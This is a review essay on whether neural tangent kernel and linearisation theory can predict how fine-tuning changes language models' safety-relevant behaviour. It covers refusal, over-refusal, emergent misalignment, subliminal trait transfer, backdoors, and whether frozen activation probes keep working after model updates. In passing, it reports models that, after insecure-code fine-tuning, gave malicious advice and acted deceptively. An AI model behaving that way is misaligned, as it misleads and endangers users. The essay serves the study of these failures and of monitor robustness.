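# Whether kernel approximations can describe the safety-relevant behaviour of language models that learn features

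## Kernels, linearisation and feature learning

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a neural network changes as it trains. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes a little at a time to move the outputs towards the desired ones. For any two inputs, the NTK measures how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the NTK and proved that it stays constant throughout training in a network of unlimited width. Training then reduces to kernel regression, an old statistical method whose result can be calculated directly from a formula.

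However, the internal features of such a network, meaning the patterns of activity by which its hidden layers represent an input, barely change during training. The features of language models do change, certainly in pretraining and to a disputed degree in later fine-tuning. It is therefore an open question how much of a language model's safety-relevant behaviour a kernel can describe, and the answer depends a good deal on what the kernel is used for.

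### Language-model training and the behaviours at stake

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example responses, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model's own answers when they pass an automatic check, such as a test suite for code. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the pretrained weights and training only small low-rank matrices added to them. Researchers often study a model's internal activations with a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from them, such as whether a request is harmful.

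Safety-relevant behaviour includes refusal, which means declining the requests a model should decline while still answering harmless ones. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this weakening from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes misaligned behaviour on a much wider range of prompts. The best-known case is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). They fine-tuned models to write insecure code that the prompts had not asked for, and the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in unrelated conversations. Control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as teaching material, did not.

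Hidden traits include those that a model can pick up from another model by training on data the other model wrote. The traits pass through signals in the data that a reader would not notice, an effect called subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new fine-tuning tasks, with preferences for particular animals as the trait. Hidden traits also include backdoors, which are behaviours that stay dormant until a trigger appears in the prompt, and a model's confidence, where the concern is whether the model is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

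Developers usually find out whether a fine-tuning run will produce any of this by doing the run and testing the result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models mastered the target task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. The paper recommends measuring alignment at intermediate checkpoints. This is sensible, but the developer still has to pay for the run, and a test finds only what its designer thought to look for. A closed-form account, a formula that takes the training data and returns the trained model's outputs, would let a developer predict how a dataset would affect the response to any prompt before training, and trace a bad output to the examples behind it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin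 and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that a technology is difficult to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly.

### From one training step to a kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ at input x, and take the output to be a single number, such as the score a language model gives to one possible next token. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the output at x rises as that weight rises. Now let the network take one training step on a different input x′. A loss ℓ measures how far the output at x′ is from its target, ℓ′ is the derivative of that loss with respect to the output, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Gradient descent and the chain rule give:

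Δθ = −η · ℓ′ · ∇f(x′; θ)

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x; θ) · Δθ

Δf(x) ≈ −η · ℓ′ · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

K is the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the two gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). If the outputs at x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large and positive, and a step that raises one output raises the other. If the gradients are at right angles, K is zero and the step does not change the output at x. If K is negative, the two outputs move in opposite directions.

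The kernel can also describe spillover from narrow training. If x′ is an insecure-code example and x is an unrelated question about ethics, K(x, x′) measures how strongly training on x′ changes the model's output on x. *Follow the Gradient* uses much the same idea to test whether the gradients of insecure-code examples align with the gradients of the harmful outputs that the misaligned models produce.

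So far the only approximation is that the step is small. The formula holds for any differentiable network at any weights. But K depends on θ, which changes with every step, so a kernel computed before the first step may be inaccurate by the thousandth.

### Infinite width and the closed-form solution

Jacot and colleagues found a setting in which the initial kernel can be used throughout training. They took a fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, drew its weights at random from a Gaussian distribution, and let the number of units in each hidden layer go to infinity. At finite width the initial kernel is random because the weights are, but in the limit it converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. Their second theorem is that the kernel stays at that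 limit during training if the nonlinearity is smooth enough, over any finite period in which the total training signal stays bounded. Roughly, the network has so many weights that each barely needs to move for the output to change by an ordinary amount.

With a constant kernel and a squared-error loss, training obeys a linear differential equation with an exact solution. Let X stand for all the training inputs, y for their targets, f₀ for the network before training, I for the identity matrix and t for training time:

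fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · (I − e^(−η K(X, X) t)) · (y − f₀(X))

The last bracket in the formula contains the untrained network's errors on the training set. The bracket before it gives the share of those errors that training has removed by time t, and the two kernel terms extend these corrections to the new input x. As t grows, the exponential goes to zero, leaving kernel regression. The network then fits the training targets exactly, as long as K(X, X) is invertible, and elsewhere its prediction depends on how similar x is to each training input, as measured by K.

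The same formula gives the order of learning. The initial error can be split into components along the eigenvectors of K(X, X), which are the patterns across the training set that the kernel only rescales. The component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−ηλt), so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. Jacot and colleagues gave this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the small-eigenvalue patterns, which tend to be noise. If a constant kernel governed fine-tuning, a developer could in principle calculate whether a model would learn its task before it became misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* established that order by testing checkpoints.

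The computation needed to invert K(X, X) grows with the cube of the number of training examples. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, raises the more basic objection that the network enters the solution only through a kernel fixed before training, so changes inside the network during training cannot affect the outcome.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, restated the result in terms of the weights. A sufficiently wide network trains like its linearised model, the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

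f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The linearised model is linear in the weights but still a complicated function of the input x. Given the initial outputs and the initial kernel, one can calculate how it trains under squared loss without running gradient descent. Lee and colleagues also used the name "empirical" for the kernel of a finite-width network, which depends on the network's particular weights.

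The empirical NTK is the version that matters for language models because they have finite width and their fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, a case the 2018 theorem does not cover. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when networks with transformer decoders, the architecture of most language models, start from pretrained weights, but again only if the width and hidden dimension are large enough. We cannot tell from such a theorem whether a given model is wide enough. In the 2018 experiments, the kernel of a network 500 units wide visibly grew within 200 training steps, while at a width of 10,000 it barely changed. Kernel drift, the change in the empirical NTK between two points in training, therefore needs to be measured for language models.

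### Two conditions for kernel behaviour

Describing a whole run with one kernel takes two separate assumptions. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state them separately, for a network that may start from pretrained weights:

- **Linearisation.** The change in the output over a training step is close to what the first-order Taylor expansion gives.
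- **Fixed features.** The gradient of the output at any given input stays close to what it was before training.

Linearisation gives a kernel expression for each training step, and if the features stay fixed, the kernel is the same at every step. When both hold with small enough errors, the steps add up, and the model linearised around the pretrained weights is accurate for the entire run.

Keeping features fixed is a much more demanding condition than linearisation at each step. With a small enough learning rate, linearisation holds from step to step for nearly any smooth network. The features can still change, because thousands of small steps may move the weights to a region where the gradients are quite different. Each step then follows the kernel formula with the current kernel, but the initial kernel is no longer accurate.

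The right kernel also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the plain inner product of gradients is not quite correct. Malladi and colleagues derive a replacement that uses the signs of the gradient entries and applies to the early stage of training.

### Lazy and rich training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that a large output scale can keep the kernel nearly constant even without infinite width. Their argument applies to any smooth model whose output is zero at the start of training. When that output is multiplied by a large factor α, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to reach the target, and the gradients hardly change over so short a distance. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α, and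 the gap between the model and its linearised version shrinks at the same rate. They called this lazy training. The kernel and the internal features stay almost constant in the lazy regime, whereas the features change substantially in the rich, or feature-learning, regime.

A model with two weights is enough to show the difference. Its output is s(ab − 1), where s is the output scale and the weights a and b both start at 1, so the output starts at 0. The target is 3. The gradient is (sb, sa), so the kernel of the single input with itself is s²(a² + b²), which is 2s² at the start. The weights start equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal. Training ends when ab = 1 + 3/s, and by then the kernel has grown by the same factor.

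The linearised model is s((a − 1) + (b − 1)). Its output reaches 3 when the weights a and b have each risen by 1.5/s. With those weights, the true network outputs 3 + 2.25/s, because the linearised model leaves out the term s(a − 1)(b − 1).

| | s = 1 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel before training | 2 | 20,000 |
| Kernel after training | 8 | 20,600 |
| Growth of the kernel | fourfold | 3% |
| Weights chosen by the linearised model | 2.5 | 1.015 |
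| True output at those weights (target 3) | 5.25 | 3.02 |

Chizat and colleagues give a test for lazy training that can be applied before training starts. For squared loss, the test quantity is the initial distance from the target times the size of the model's second derivative, divided by the square of the size of its first derivative. A value far below 1 guarantees lazy training. Here the value is 1.5/s, which is 1.5 in the left column and 0.015 in the right. A model can still train lazily when the value is large.

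The same contrast appears in networks with many units. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a target network with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the target network uses. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Wide networks need not be in the lazy regime, because maximal update parametrisation (muP), a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates, keeps features changing at any width.

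Lazy training can reduce accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, both normally and at a scale so large that the networks were effectively linearised. Linearisation reduced test accuracy from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for ResNet. Older methods that use untrained features had reached 82% to 84%. These drops are weaker evidence for the value of feature learning than their size suggests, because the linearised networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute results of this kind to a badly conditioned linear problem, so some of the shortfall may be a failure of optimisation. The networks also started from random weights, whereas a pretrained language model already has useful features when fine-tuning begins.

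### Forecasts, next steps and old scores

It is easy to run together uses of kernels and gradients that need quite different things to be true.

The most ambitious use is to forecast a whole fine-tuning run from a kernel computed at the pretrained weights and never updated. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) do this by using the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues to predict, before any training, how well LoRA will perform. The forecast works only if both of Malladi and colleagues' conditions hold until the run ends. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues encourage this with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. In the two-weight example, such a forecast succeeds at s = 100 and fails badly at s = 1.

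A kernel recomputed at the current weights describes only the next training step. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses such a kernel to study over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. It takes a formula by Ren and Sutherland in which the kernel carries a time index, and applies it to the first token of the model's reply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, extends the same analysis to SFT, to training on preferences between answers and to reinforcement learning. The analysis requires only that the step be small, so it works as well at s = 1 as at s = 100. It cannot by itself predict where a run will end, because the kernel at step 500 can be computed only after the model has trained for 500 steps.

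Some safety tools score a model's features or gradients without predicting anything about training. A developer calibrates the score, fine-tunes the model, and keeps using the old score. Examples include linear probes, anomaly detectors with a fixed threshold, and many uncertainty estimates. Suppose that in the two-weight example an alarm sounds whenever the squared length of the gradient exceeds 4. At s = 1 the squared length rises from 2 to 8 during training, so the alarm ends up sounding for an input that has not changed. But if the squared length had grown fourfold for every input, ranking inputs by it would work as well as before. Conversely, the kernel as a whole can change little while the one direction that a probe uses changes a lot. Measuring kernel drift is therefore not enough to show whether an old score still works.

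According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), developers often train an activation monitor once and keep using it as the model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that such frozen probes lost accuracy after fine-tuning, and that retraining them on the updated model's activations recovered most of the loss. The information was usually still in the model, but no longer along the direction the old probe read.

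## The case that fine-tuning stays close to linear

On this view, pretraining does all the feature learning, and fine-tuning only changes how much each feature affects the output. Before fine-tuning, a language model can already distinguish praise from complaint, working code from broken code, and harmful requests from harmless ones. A short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate therefore doesn't require new features and is unlikely to produce them.

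In the linearised model, the features are the entries of the gradient at the pretrained weights, and fine-tuning only chooses a coefficient for each. The kernel at those weights therefore contains whatever pretraining has learned. If fine-tuning stays close to this model, a developer could forecast a run from the pretrained model and the data alone, and the run could only produce traits that some combination of the existing gradients can express.

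For language models, this view goes back to Malladi and colleagues, who asked why a model with over 100 million weights does not badly overfit when fine-tuned on a few dozen examples. Kernel regression could explain this because, with 16 examples in each of two classes, it fits only 64 coefficients, one for each pairing of an example with a class, however many weights the model has. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt had already found in 2022 that kernel regression at pretrained weights came within six percentage points of real fine-tuning in image recognition.

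### Tasks that pretraining has nearly solved

The theory starts from the prompt, which turns classification into the fill-in-the-blank problem that models such as RoBERTa were pretrained on. To classify a film review, for example, the developer adds "It was" and a blank after the review, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as the missing word.

Here ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For the usual classification loss, it is the difference between the model's probability for a label and the correct value of 0 or 1. Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if ℓ′ goes to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider. This means that wider models do better at the task before fine-tuning, and an infinitely wide one does it perfectly.

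Both kernel conditions follow from a small ℓ′. To first order, one step on x′ changes f(x) by −η ℓ′ K(x, x′), as before. If H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output at x, the step also has these effects:

second-order change in f(x) ≈ ½ η² ℓ′² ∇f(x′)ᵀ H(x) ∇f(x′)

change in ∇f(x) ≈ −η ℓ′ H(x) ∇f(x′)

The first-order change shrinks in proportion to ℓ′ and the second-order change in proportion to its square, so the first-order change dominates when ℓ′ is small, which satisfies the linearisation condition. The change in the gradient also goes to zero, so the features stay fixed. The full proof covers any fixed number of steps and a broad class of architectures, including transformers. It assumes that outputs stay bounded as width grows and that training can still change them. It also allows pretraining in the rich regime, which is essential because the kernel view depends on pretraining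 having learned something.

The drawback is that a perfectly natural task leaves the model nothing to learn. The theorem therefore divides every change by the largest ℓ′ in the training data, so it describes the small corrections a nearly perfect model still needs. It does not cover the common practice of adding a new classification layer with random weights, because ℓ′ then starts out large at any width.

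Measurements on real models provide little support for the condition. Malladi and colleagues compared the average ℓ′ in RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks. In the larger model, it was lower on four tasks, the same on two and higher on three, and it ranged from 0.25 to 0.52. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. But these values are far from zero, so any kernel behaviour in RoBERTa must have an explanation beyond the limit.

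### A kernel for Adam

Adam needs a different kernel because it divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Early in training, with a small learning rate, recent gradients are all much alike, so the ratio is close to +1 or −1 and every weight moves about the same distance. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters. Malladi and colleagues prove that if training with such sign-only steps shows kernel behaviour, then:

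Δf(x) ≈ −η · sign(ℓ′) · K_sign(x, x′), where K_sign(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))

The sign kernel is not symmetric. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradient (3, 0.1) at x and (1, −1) at x′. The plain kernel is 2.9 in both directions. Under the sign kernel, training on x′ affects x with strength 2.9, but training on x does not affect x′, because 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The plain kernel could therefore give wrong predictions of how narrow training with Adam spills over to unrelated prompts.

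The formula also no longer includes the size of ℓ′, so steps don't shrink as the model approaches the right answer. To keep the natural-task argument, the proof has to assume that the fine-tuning learning rate is smaller than the pretraining rate by a factor that shrinks with ℓ′. Developers do use lower rates for fine-tuning, but they don't set them by that rule.

Sign-only fine-tuning scored about as well as Adam in the few-shot experiments. The asymmetric kernel was harder to use because it needs a non-standard solver for kernel regression. On TREC, a question-classification task, the asymmetric kernel scored 22.7% with 16 examples per class, compared with 58.1% for a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients and 79.6% for Adam. Late in training, the approximation may fail altogether. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel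 can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

### Results on fourteen tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in hidden words, on 14 classification tasks, eight with single sentences and six with sentence pairs. For each task, they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They fine-tuned the model on each set. Separately, they ran kernel regression on each set using the pretrained model's kernel, and added the result to the pretrained model's outputs.

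They report that the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and that 8 of those showed kernel behaviour during fine-tuning. The table gives test scores for four tasks under plain stochastic gradient descent, and includes a further experiment with 512 examples per class. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive; in MRPC, whether two sentences paraphrase each other; and in MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither.

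| Task | Kernel / fine-tuning, 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.3 / 89.0 | 89.2 / 89.7 | 91.0 / 92.0 |
| MRPC (F1 score) | 73.4 / 73.9 | 79.2 / 82.8 | 80.7 / 89.2 |
| MNLI | 53.0 / 59.2 | 60.4 / 68.7 | 67.4 / 78.4 |
| TREC | 56.0 / 80.3 | 77.8 / 93.2 | 88.2 / 97.2 |

The kernel performs about as well as fine-tuning on SST-2 at every size, but much worse on TREC. Malladi and colleagues attribute the TREC gap to the prompt, which joins the blank to the question with only a colon. They give similar reasons for other failures, such as the one on MNLI, where putting "Maybe" between the two sentences often produces ungrammatical text.

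Such explanations are easy to find after the fact, but one experiment tests the idea directly. When Malladi and colleagues reduced the SST-2 prompt to just a blank, the accuracy of fine-tuning with 16 examples fell only from 89.0% to 88.1%, while the kernel's fell from 88.3% to 78.3%. With a new classification layer instead of a prompt, fine-tuning reached 79.7% and the kernel 62.3%. A good prompt helps the kernel much more than it helps fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning can do well in a way that the fixed kernel does not capture.

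Other results fit the theory badly. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored 48.1% on MNLI and 49.8% on the similar task SNLI, well above the one in three expected by chance, yet the kernel did poorly on both. On QNLI and RTE, which have two classes, RoBERTa started close to chance, at 51.2% and 53.1%, and the kernel could often solve them. If kernel behaviour came from the model already being nearly able to do a task, the kernel should have done better on MNLI and SNLI than on QNLI and RTE. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand tasks of this type.

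### Thresholds set by hand

The theory gives no numerical cut-offs, so Malladi and colleagues chose their own. They urge readers to look at the underlying scores, which is good advice because the count of eight tasks depends on three lenient criteria.

The kernel "solves" a task if it reaches 90% of the fine-tuned score, regardless of how well the pretrained model already did. On CR, a set of customer reviews, the pretrained model scored 86.2% and the fine-tuned model 94.3% with 64 examples per class, so a kernel that learned nothing would have passed. The kernel's actual score of 93.7% is a real success, but the criterion does not distinguish it from no improvement.

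Linearisation counts as holding if the linearised model recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On SST-5, which grades reviews on a five-point scale, Adam raised accuracy from 32.6% to 48.5% with 64 examples per class, and the linearised model reached 42.9%. It recovered 65% of the gain, which passes comfortably, although its accuracy was still 5.6 points below that of the fine-tuned model. The test is also fairly easy because it puts the final weights from fine-tuning into the linearised model. Passing it does not show that anyone could have predicted those weights, so kernel regression is the more relevant test for forecasting.

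Features count as fixed if the entries of the kernel change by less than 2 on average, relative to their size before training. An entry that triples has changed by 2, and so has one that flips its sign. On SST-2 with 64 examples per class, the average change was 0.66, so the kernel was hardly constant, although a few entries that started near zero could have inflated the average. Uniform growth of the whole kernel would also inflate it, but such growth does little harm because it acts like a higher learning rate. The cosine between two kernels, a common alternative measure, ignores this growth. Under Adam, all 14 tasks stayed below 2, including TREC, so this threshold does not separate the tasks that the kernel describes from those that it does not.

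On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, the kernel solved the task, but the best Adam run did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues suggest that Adam would have solved the task within the kernel regime at a very small learning rate, and that they ended up with a larger one because they chose it for the best score. Whether fine-tuning stays close to linear therefore depends partly on the training settings, which developers choose for performance.

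### Keeping the weights close by force

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues train for kernel behaviour by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², for moving the weights θ away from their pretrained values θ₀, where λ sets the strength. In practice, the penalty acts only when a small move back towards θ₀ would not raise the training error.

They then bound the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version, for squared loss and very small gradient steps. Let E be the initial training error, and let L and M be upper bounds on how fast the outputs and the gradients, respectively, change as the weights move. The argument has three steps.

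1. The penalty limits how far the weights can go: ‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ. This never exceeds 2LE/λ, whereas without a penalty the limit grows in proportion to training time t.
2. Weights that stay close keep the kernel close: ‖Kₜ − K₀‖ ≤ 2LM‖θₜ − θ₀‖.
3. Adding up the effect of the kernel's change over time, together with the effect of the penalty, gives:

gap at time t ≤ 2L²E · (4ME/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

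A stronger penalty shrinks the term 4ME/λ, which comes from the changing kernel, but not the 1 beside it. The 1 arises because the penalty limits how closely the network fits the data, while the linearised model it is compared with has no penalty. The bound also keeps growing with t, though in the long run it grows linearly rather than with the square of t, as it would without a penalty.

With a very strong penalty, the theorem's bound reaches E, the size of the entire initial error, at a time of about 1/(2L²). By then, training with a fixed kernel can have removed at most about 63% of the error, even in the pattern it learns fastest. The theorem is informative early in a run, or when M is small enough that the network was nearly linear to begin with. It does not guarantee that a penalised model ends up near its linearised version.

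The experiments are therefore more important than the bound. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on two tasks, SST-2 and CoLA, with LoRA at rank 8, using AdamW (a variant of Adam) and the usual classification loss. In CoLA, the model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: distance from pretrained weights | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
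| CoLA: gap to linearised model | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| CoLA: accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 80.2 | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| SST-2: distance from pretrained weights | 2.52 | 1.59 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| SST-2: gap to linearised model | 2.79 | 3.40 | 2.30 | 1.71 |
| SST-2: accuracy (%) | 91.6 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 89.3 |

A penalty of 10 barely lowers accuracy, and a penalty of 50 lowers the CoLA score by five points. The penalty keeps the weights close but is much less effective at making the model linear. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 cut the distance by 87% but the gap by only 17%, and a weak penalty of 0.1 made the gap larger than it was with no penalty. Distance in weight space is evidently a poor guide to how linear a model is, perhaps because a few directions account for most of the curvature.

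In the same work, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested whether the fixed kernel could predict accuracy before fine-tuning. They computed the kernel's condition number from only 32 examples. This is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both, and a high value means some patterns are very slow to learn. With LoRA on the key matrices of three layers, the condition number was 2,320 for CoLA, 451 for SST-2, 39 for the Yelp reviews and 9.6 for the IMDb reviews. Accuracy after training rose in the same order, from 73.3% for CoLA to 89.5% for IMDb. On Yelp, the kernel took about four minutes to compute, while fine-tuning took nearly 13 hours.

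However, a relation across four datasets could arise by chance, or because hard tasks tend to have badly conditioned kernels for reasons unrelated to linear training. Within a single dataset the relation disappears. On IMDb, different choices of layers and matrices gave condition numbers from 9.6 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 89.6%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues attribute this to the small constant, which they kept fixed although it should vary with the weights being trained. In any case, the condition number predicts only how well a model will learn the task it is trained on, not what else it will start doing.

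### Wide transformer decoders

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* covers transformer decoders, which most people now use instead of models like RoBERTa. Its theorem holds even when the task is not natural. For a network of width n, the kernel changes by at most order 1/√n during fine-tuning from pretrained weights. The error of the linearised model is of the same order, up to logarithmic factors.

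The paper uses this result to explain why a few passes over the data are usually enough. It splits the fine-tuned model's error into bias (what the model has not yet learned), variance (from fitting noise), and a remainder caused by the kernel's drift. The bound on bias and variance together falls during training, up to a maximum stopping time, while the bound on the drift term can only rise. The best time to stop balances the two bounds, and with N training examples the squared error at that time is at most of order 1/√N. Nobody can calculate this stopping time for a real task, so the experiments use held-out data to decide when to stop, as in ordinary practice.

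The theorem has a long list of assumptions:

- The task is regression, trained by gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to 1/n.
- The decoder has no positional encoding, and its attention scores are divided by the hidden dimension instead of the usual square root of it.
- The data are bounded, the noise is well behaved, and the limiting kernel is invertible on the training data.
- The difference between the pretrained model and the target function is one that the kernel can represent exactly.
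- Pretraining started from random Gaussian weights.

The proof uses the last assumption to treat pretraining itself as lazy, so the theorem is about fine-tuning a lazily pretrained network. It first shows that pretraining leaves the weights within a distance of order 1/√n from their random starting point. The network's smoothness around that point therefore extends to the pretrained weights, which keeps the kernel stable during fine-tuning.

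The decoder theorem does not need a natural task, but a model that meets its conditions has hardly learned any features, so it gives little support to the view that pretraining learns the features and fine-tuning reweights them. Malladi and colleagues allow for feature learning in pretraining, but they assume a natural task. Neither result covers a model that learned its features in pretraining and is now learning a task it cannot already do.

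The accompanying experiments use GPT-Neo, an open decoder with 1.3 billion weights. The theory implies that tasks whose kernel eigenvalues decay faster should need fewer examples. The estimated decay rates were 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for MRPC and 0.51 for RTE, and the model learned Amazon reviews most easily and RTE least easily, as predicted. This supports using the kernel at the pretrained weights to measure how well a model suits a task. The experiments did not measure how much the kernel changed during fine-tuning.

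### LoRA as a random projection

Malladi and colleagues show that LoRA, which developers often use for fine-tuning, has roughly the same kernel as full fine-tuning at the start of training, provided the rank is high enough.

Write BA for the low-rank update that LoRA adds to a weight matrix W. Say B starts with random Gaussian entries and A starts at zero (many implementations do it the other way round, which makes no difference to the argument). Let G(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to W. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀG(x), and the gradient with respect to B is zero because A is zero. The kernel of the LoRA model is therefore:

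K_LoRA(x, x′) = ⟨BᵀG(x), BᵀG(x′)⟩ = trace(G(x)ᵀ BBᵀ G(x′))

Averaged over the random draw, BBᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the average LoRA kernel equals the full kernel for W up to a constant factor. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections, the kernel from a single draw is also close to this average with high probability if the rank is large enough. In the experiments, LoRA at rank 8 scored about as well as full fine-tuning on several tasks.

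The lemma's guarantee is weaker for safety research than it may seem, because it limits the error relative to the lengths of the two gradients. If the gradients are nearly at right angles, the true kernel entry is tiny and the error can easily exceed it. This may well be the case for an insecure-code example and an unrelated question about ethics. The rank needed for a guarantee also grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. An error of 10% requires a rank in the hundreds or more, well above the usual choices.

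The argument does not apply in some common situations. Once A moves away from zero, B also trains and is no longer a random matrix independent of the data. This hardly matters if training stays lazy, but the theorem then depends on the kernel behaviour that is in dispute. Malladi and colleagues consider the theorem meaningful only for fine-tuning with prompts and plain gradient descent. Adam poses a separate problem because a random projection preserves inner products but not the signs of individual entries. Some newer variants of LoRA are not initialised randomly. PiSSA starts from the main directions of the pretrained weights, and LoRA-GA from those of the loss gradient.

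Full fine-tuning and LoRA can produce different models even when both are exactly linear. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, analyse one layer under squared loss, with a standard approximation for the curvature. To first order, a LoRA update of rank r can cover at most 2r directions in the weight matrix, so it misses anything full fine-tuning learns along further directions. The directions it covers depend on the initial values of LoRA's two matrices, B and A. With RoBERTa-base on MRPC, full fine-tuning reached 87.3% accuracy and a randomly initialised rank-8 LoRA reached 78.1%. Choosing the initial matrices from the curvature raised LoRA's accuracy to 85.0%. These runs trained a new classification layer, so they fall outside the setting in which Malladi and colleagues expect kernel behaviour. Still, a forecast made with the kernel for full fine-tuning could be fairly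 inaccurate for a low-rank LoRA run.

### From few-shot classification to post-training

Theorems show that a wide enough network fine-tunes like a kernel machine when the task is natural or pretraining was lazy, but none gives a width at which an actual model qualifies. A penalty can keep the weights close to their pretrained values, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that their linearity analysis covers only fine-tuning with that penalty. The evidence that ordinary fine-tuning stays close to linear without the penalty is empirical, and in the work reviewed here it comes from a small model on some classification tasks.

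The obvious objection is that few-shot classification has little in common with how current models are post-trained. Developers now train decoders to write long responses, on far more data and in several stages, often ending with RLVR. Malladi and colleagues list the narrow range of tasks and the single model first among their work's limitations. They also explain that going further is hard because calculating the empirical NTK takes a lot of compute.

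Their own results suggest that the amount of data matters. On MRPC, the kernel was half a point behind fine-tuning with 16 examples per class and 8.5 points behind with 512. The gap was wider at 512 than at 16 on nine of the 14 tasks, though on several of them the difference could be noise. More examples also mean more training steps in these experiments, so the weights may be more likely to leave the region where the linear approximation is good.

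A defender can reply that post-training is gentle too, since it commonly uses low learning rates, few passes over the data and often LoRA. Zheng and Proutiere also provide some indirect evidence from a larger model, LLaMA 2-7B, a decoder with seven billion weights. They used the linearised theory to derive starting matrices for LoRA. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the model solved 56.1% of a standard set of school-level questions, against 50.6% with random starting matrices. So gradients at the pretrained weights carry useful information about how a model of this size will learn to generate text. But the experiment did not measure linearity over the run, and the kernel could still change a lot after a good start.

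The size of ℓ′ is a harder problem for the view than the size of the dataset. The natural-task argument works because the model can almost do the task already, so each example requires only a small correction. Training a model to write insecure code, or to refuse requests that it used to answer, requires responses that it would rarely have produced before. Most tokens in these responses may still be easy to predict, since grammar and syntax do not change. But at the tokens where the new behaviour differs from the old, ℓ′ starts close to its maximum, and there the theory gives no reason to expect the kernel to stay fixed.

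## The case that feature learning rules out a fixed kernel

On this view, a fixed kernel is the wrong kind of model for a language model, however carefully it is computed. Language models are useful because training builds features that the network did not start with, such as representations of grammar or of what a piece of code does, and a fixed kernel leaves that process out. If the process continues during fine-tuning, a forecast from the pretrained kernel describes a different kind of learner, and making the model bigger will not remove that difference.

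The theory behind this argument is strong, but most of it concerns networks trained from random weights. There is less evidence from fine-tuning, and it is more mixed.

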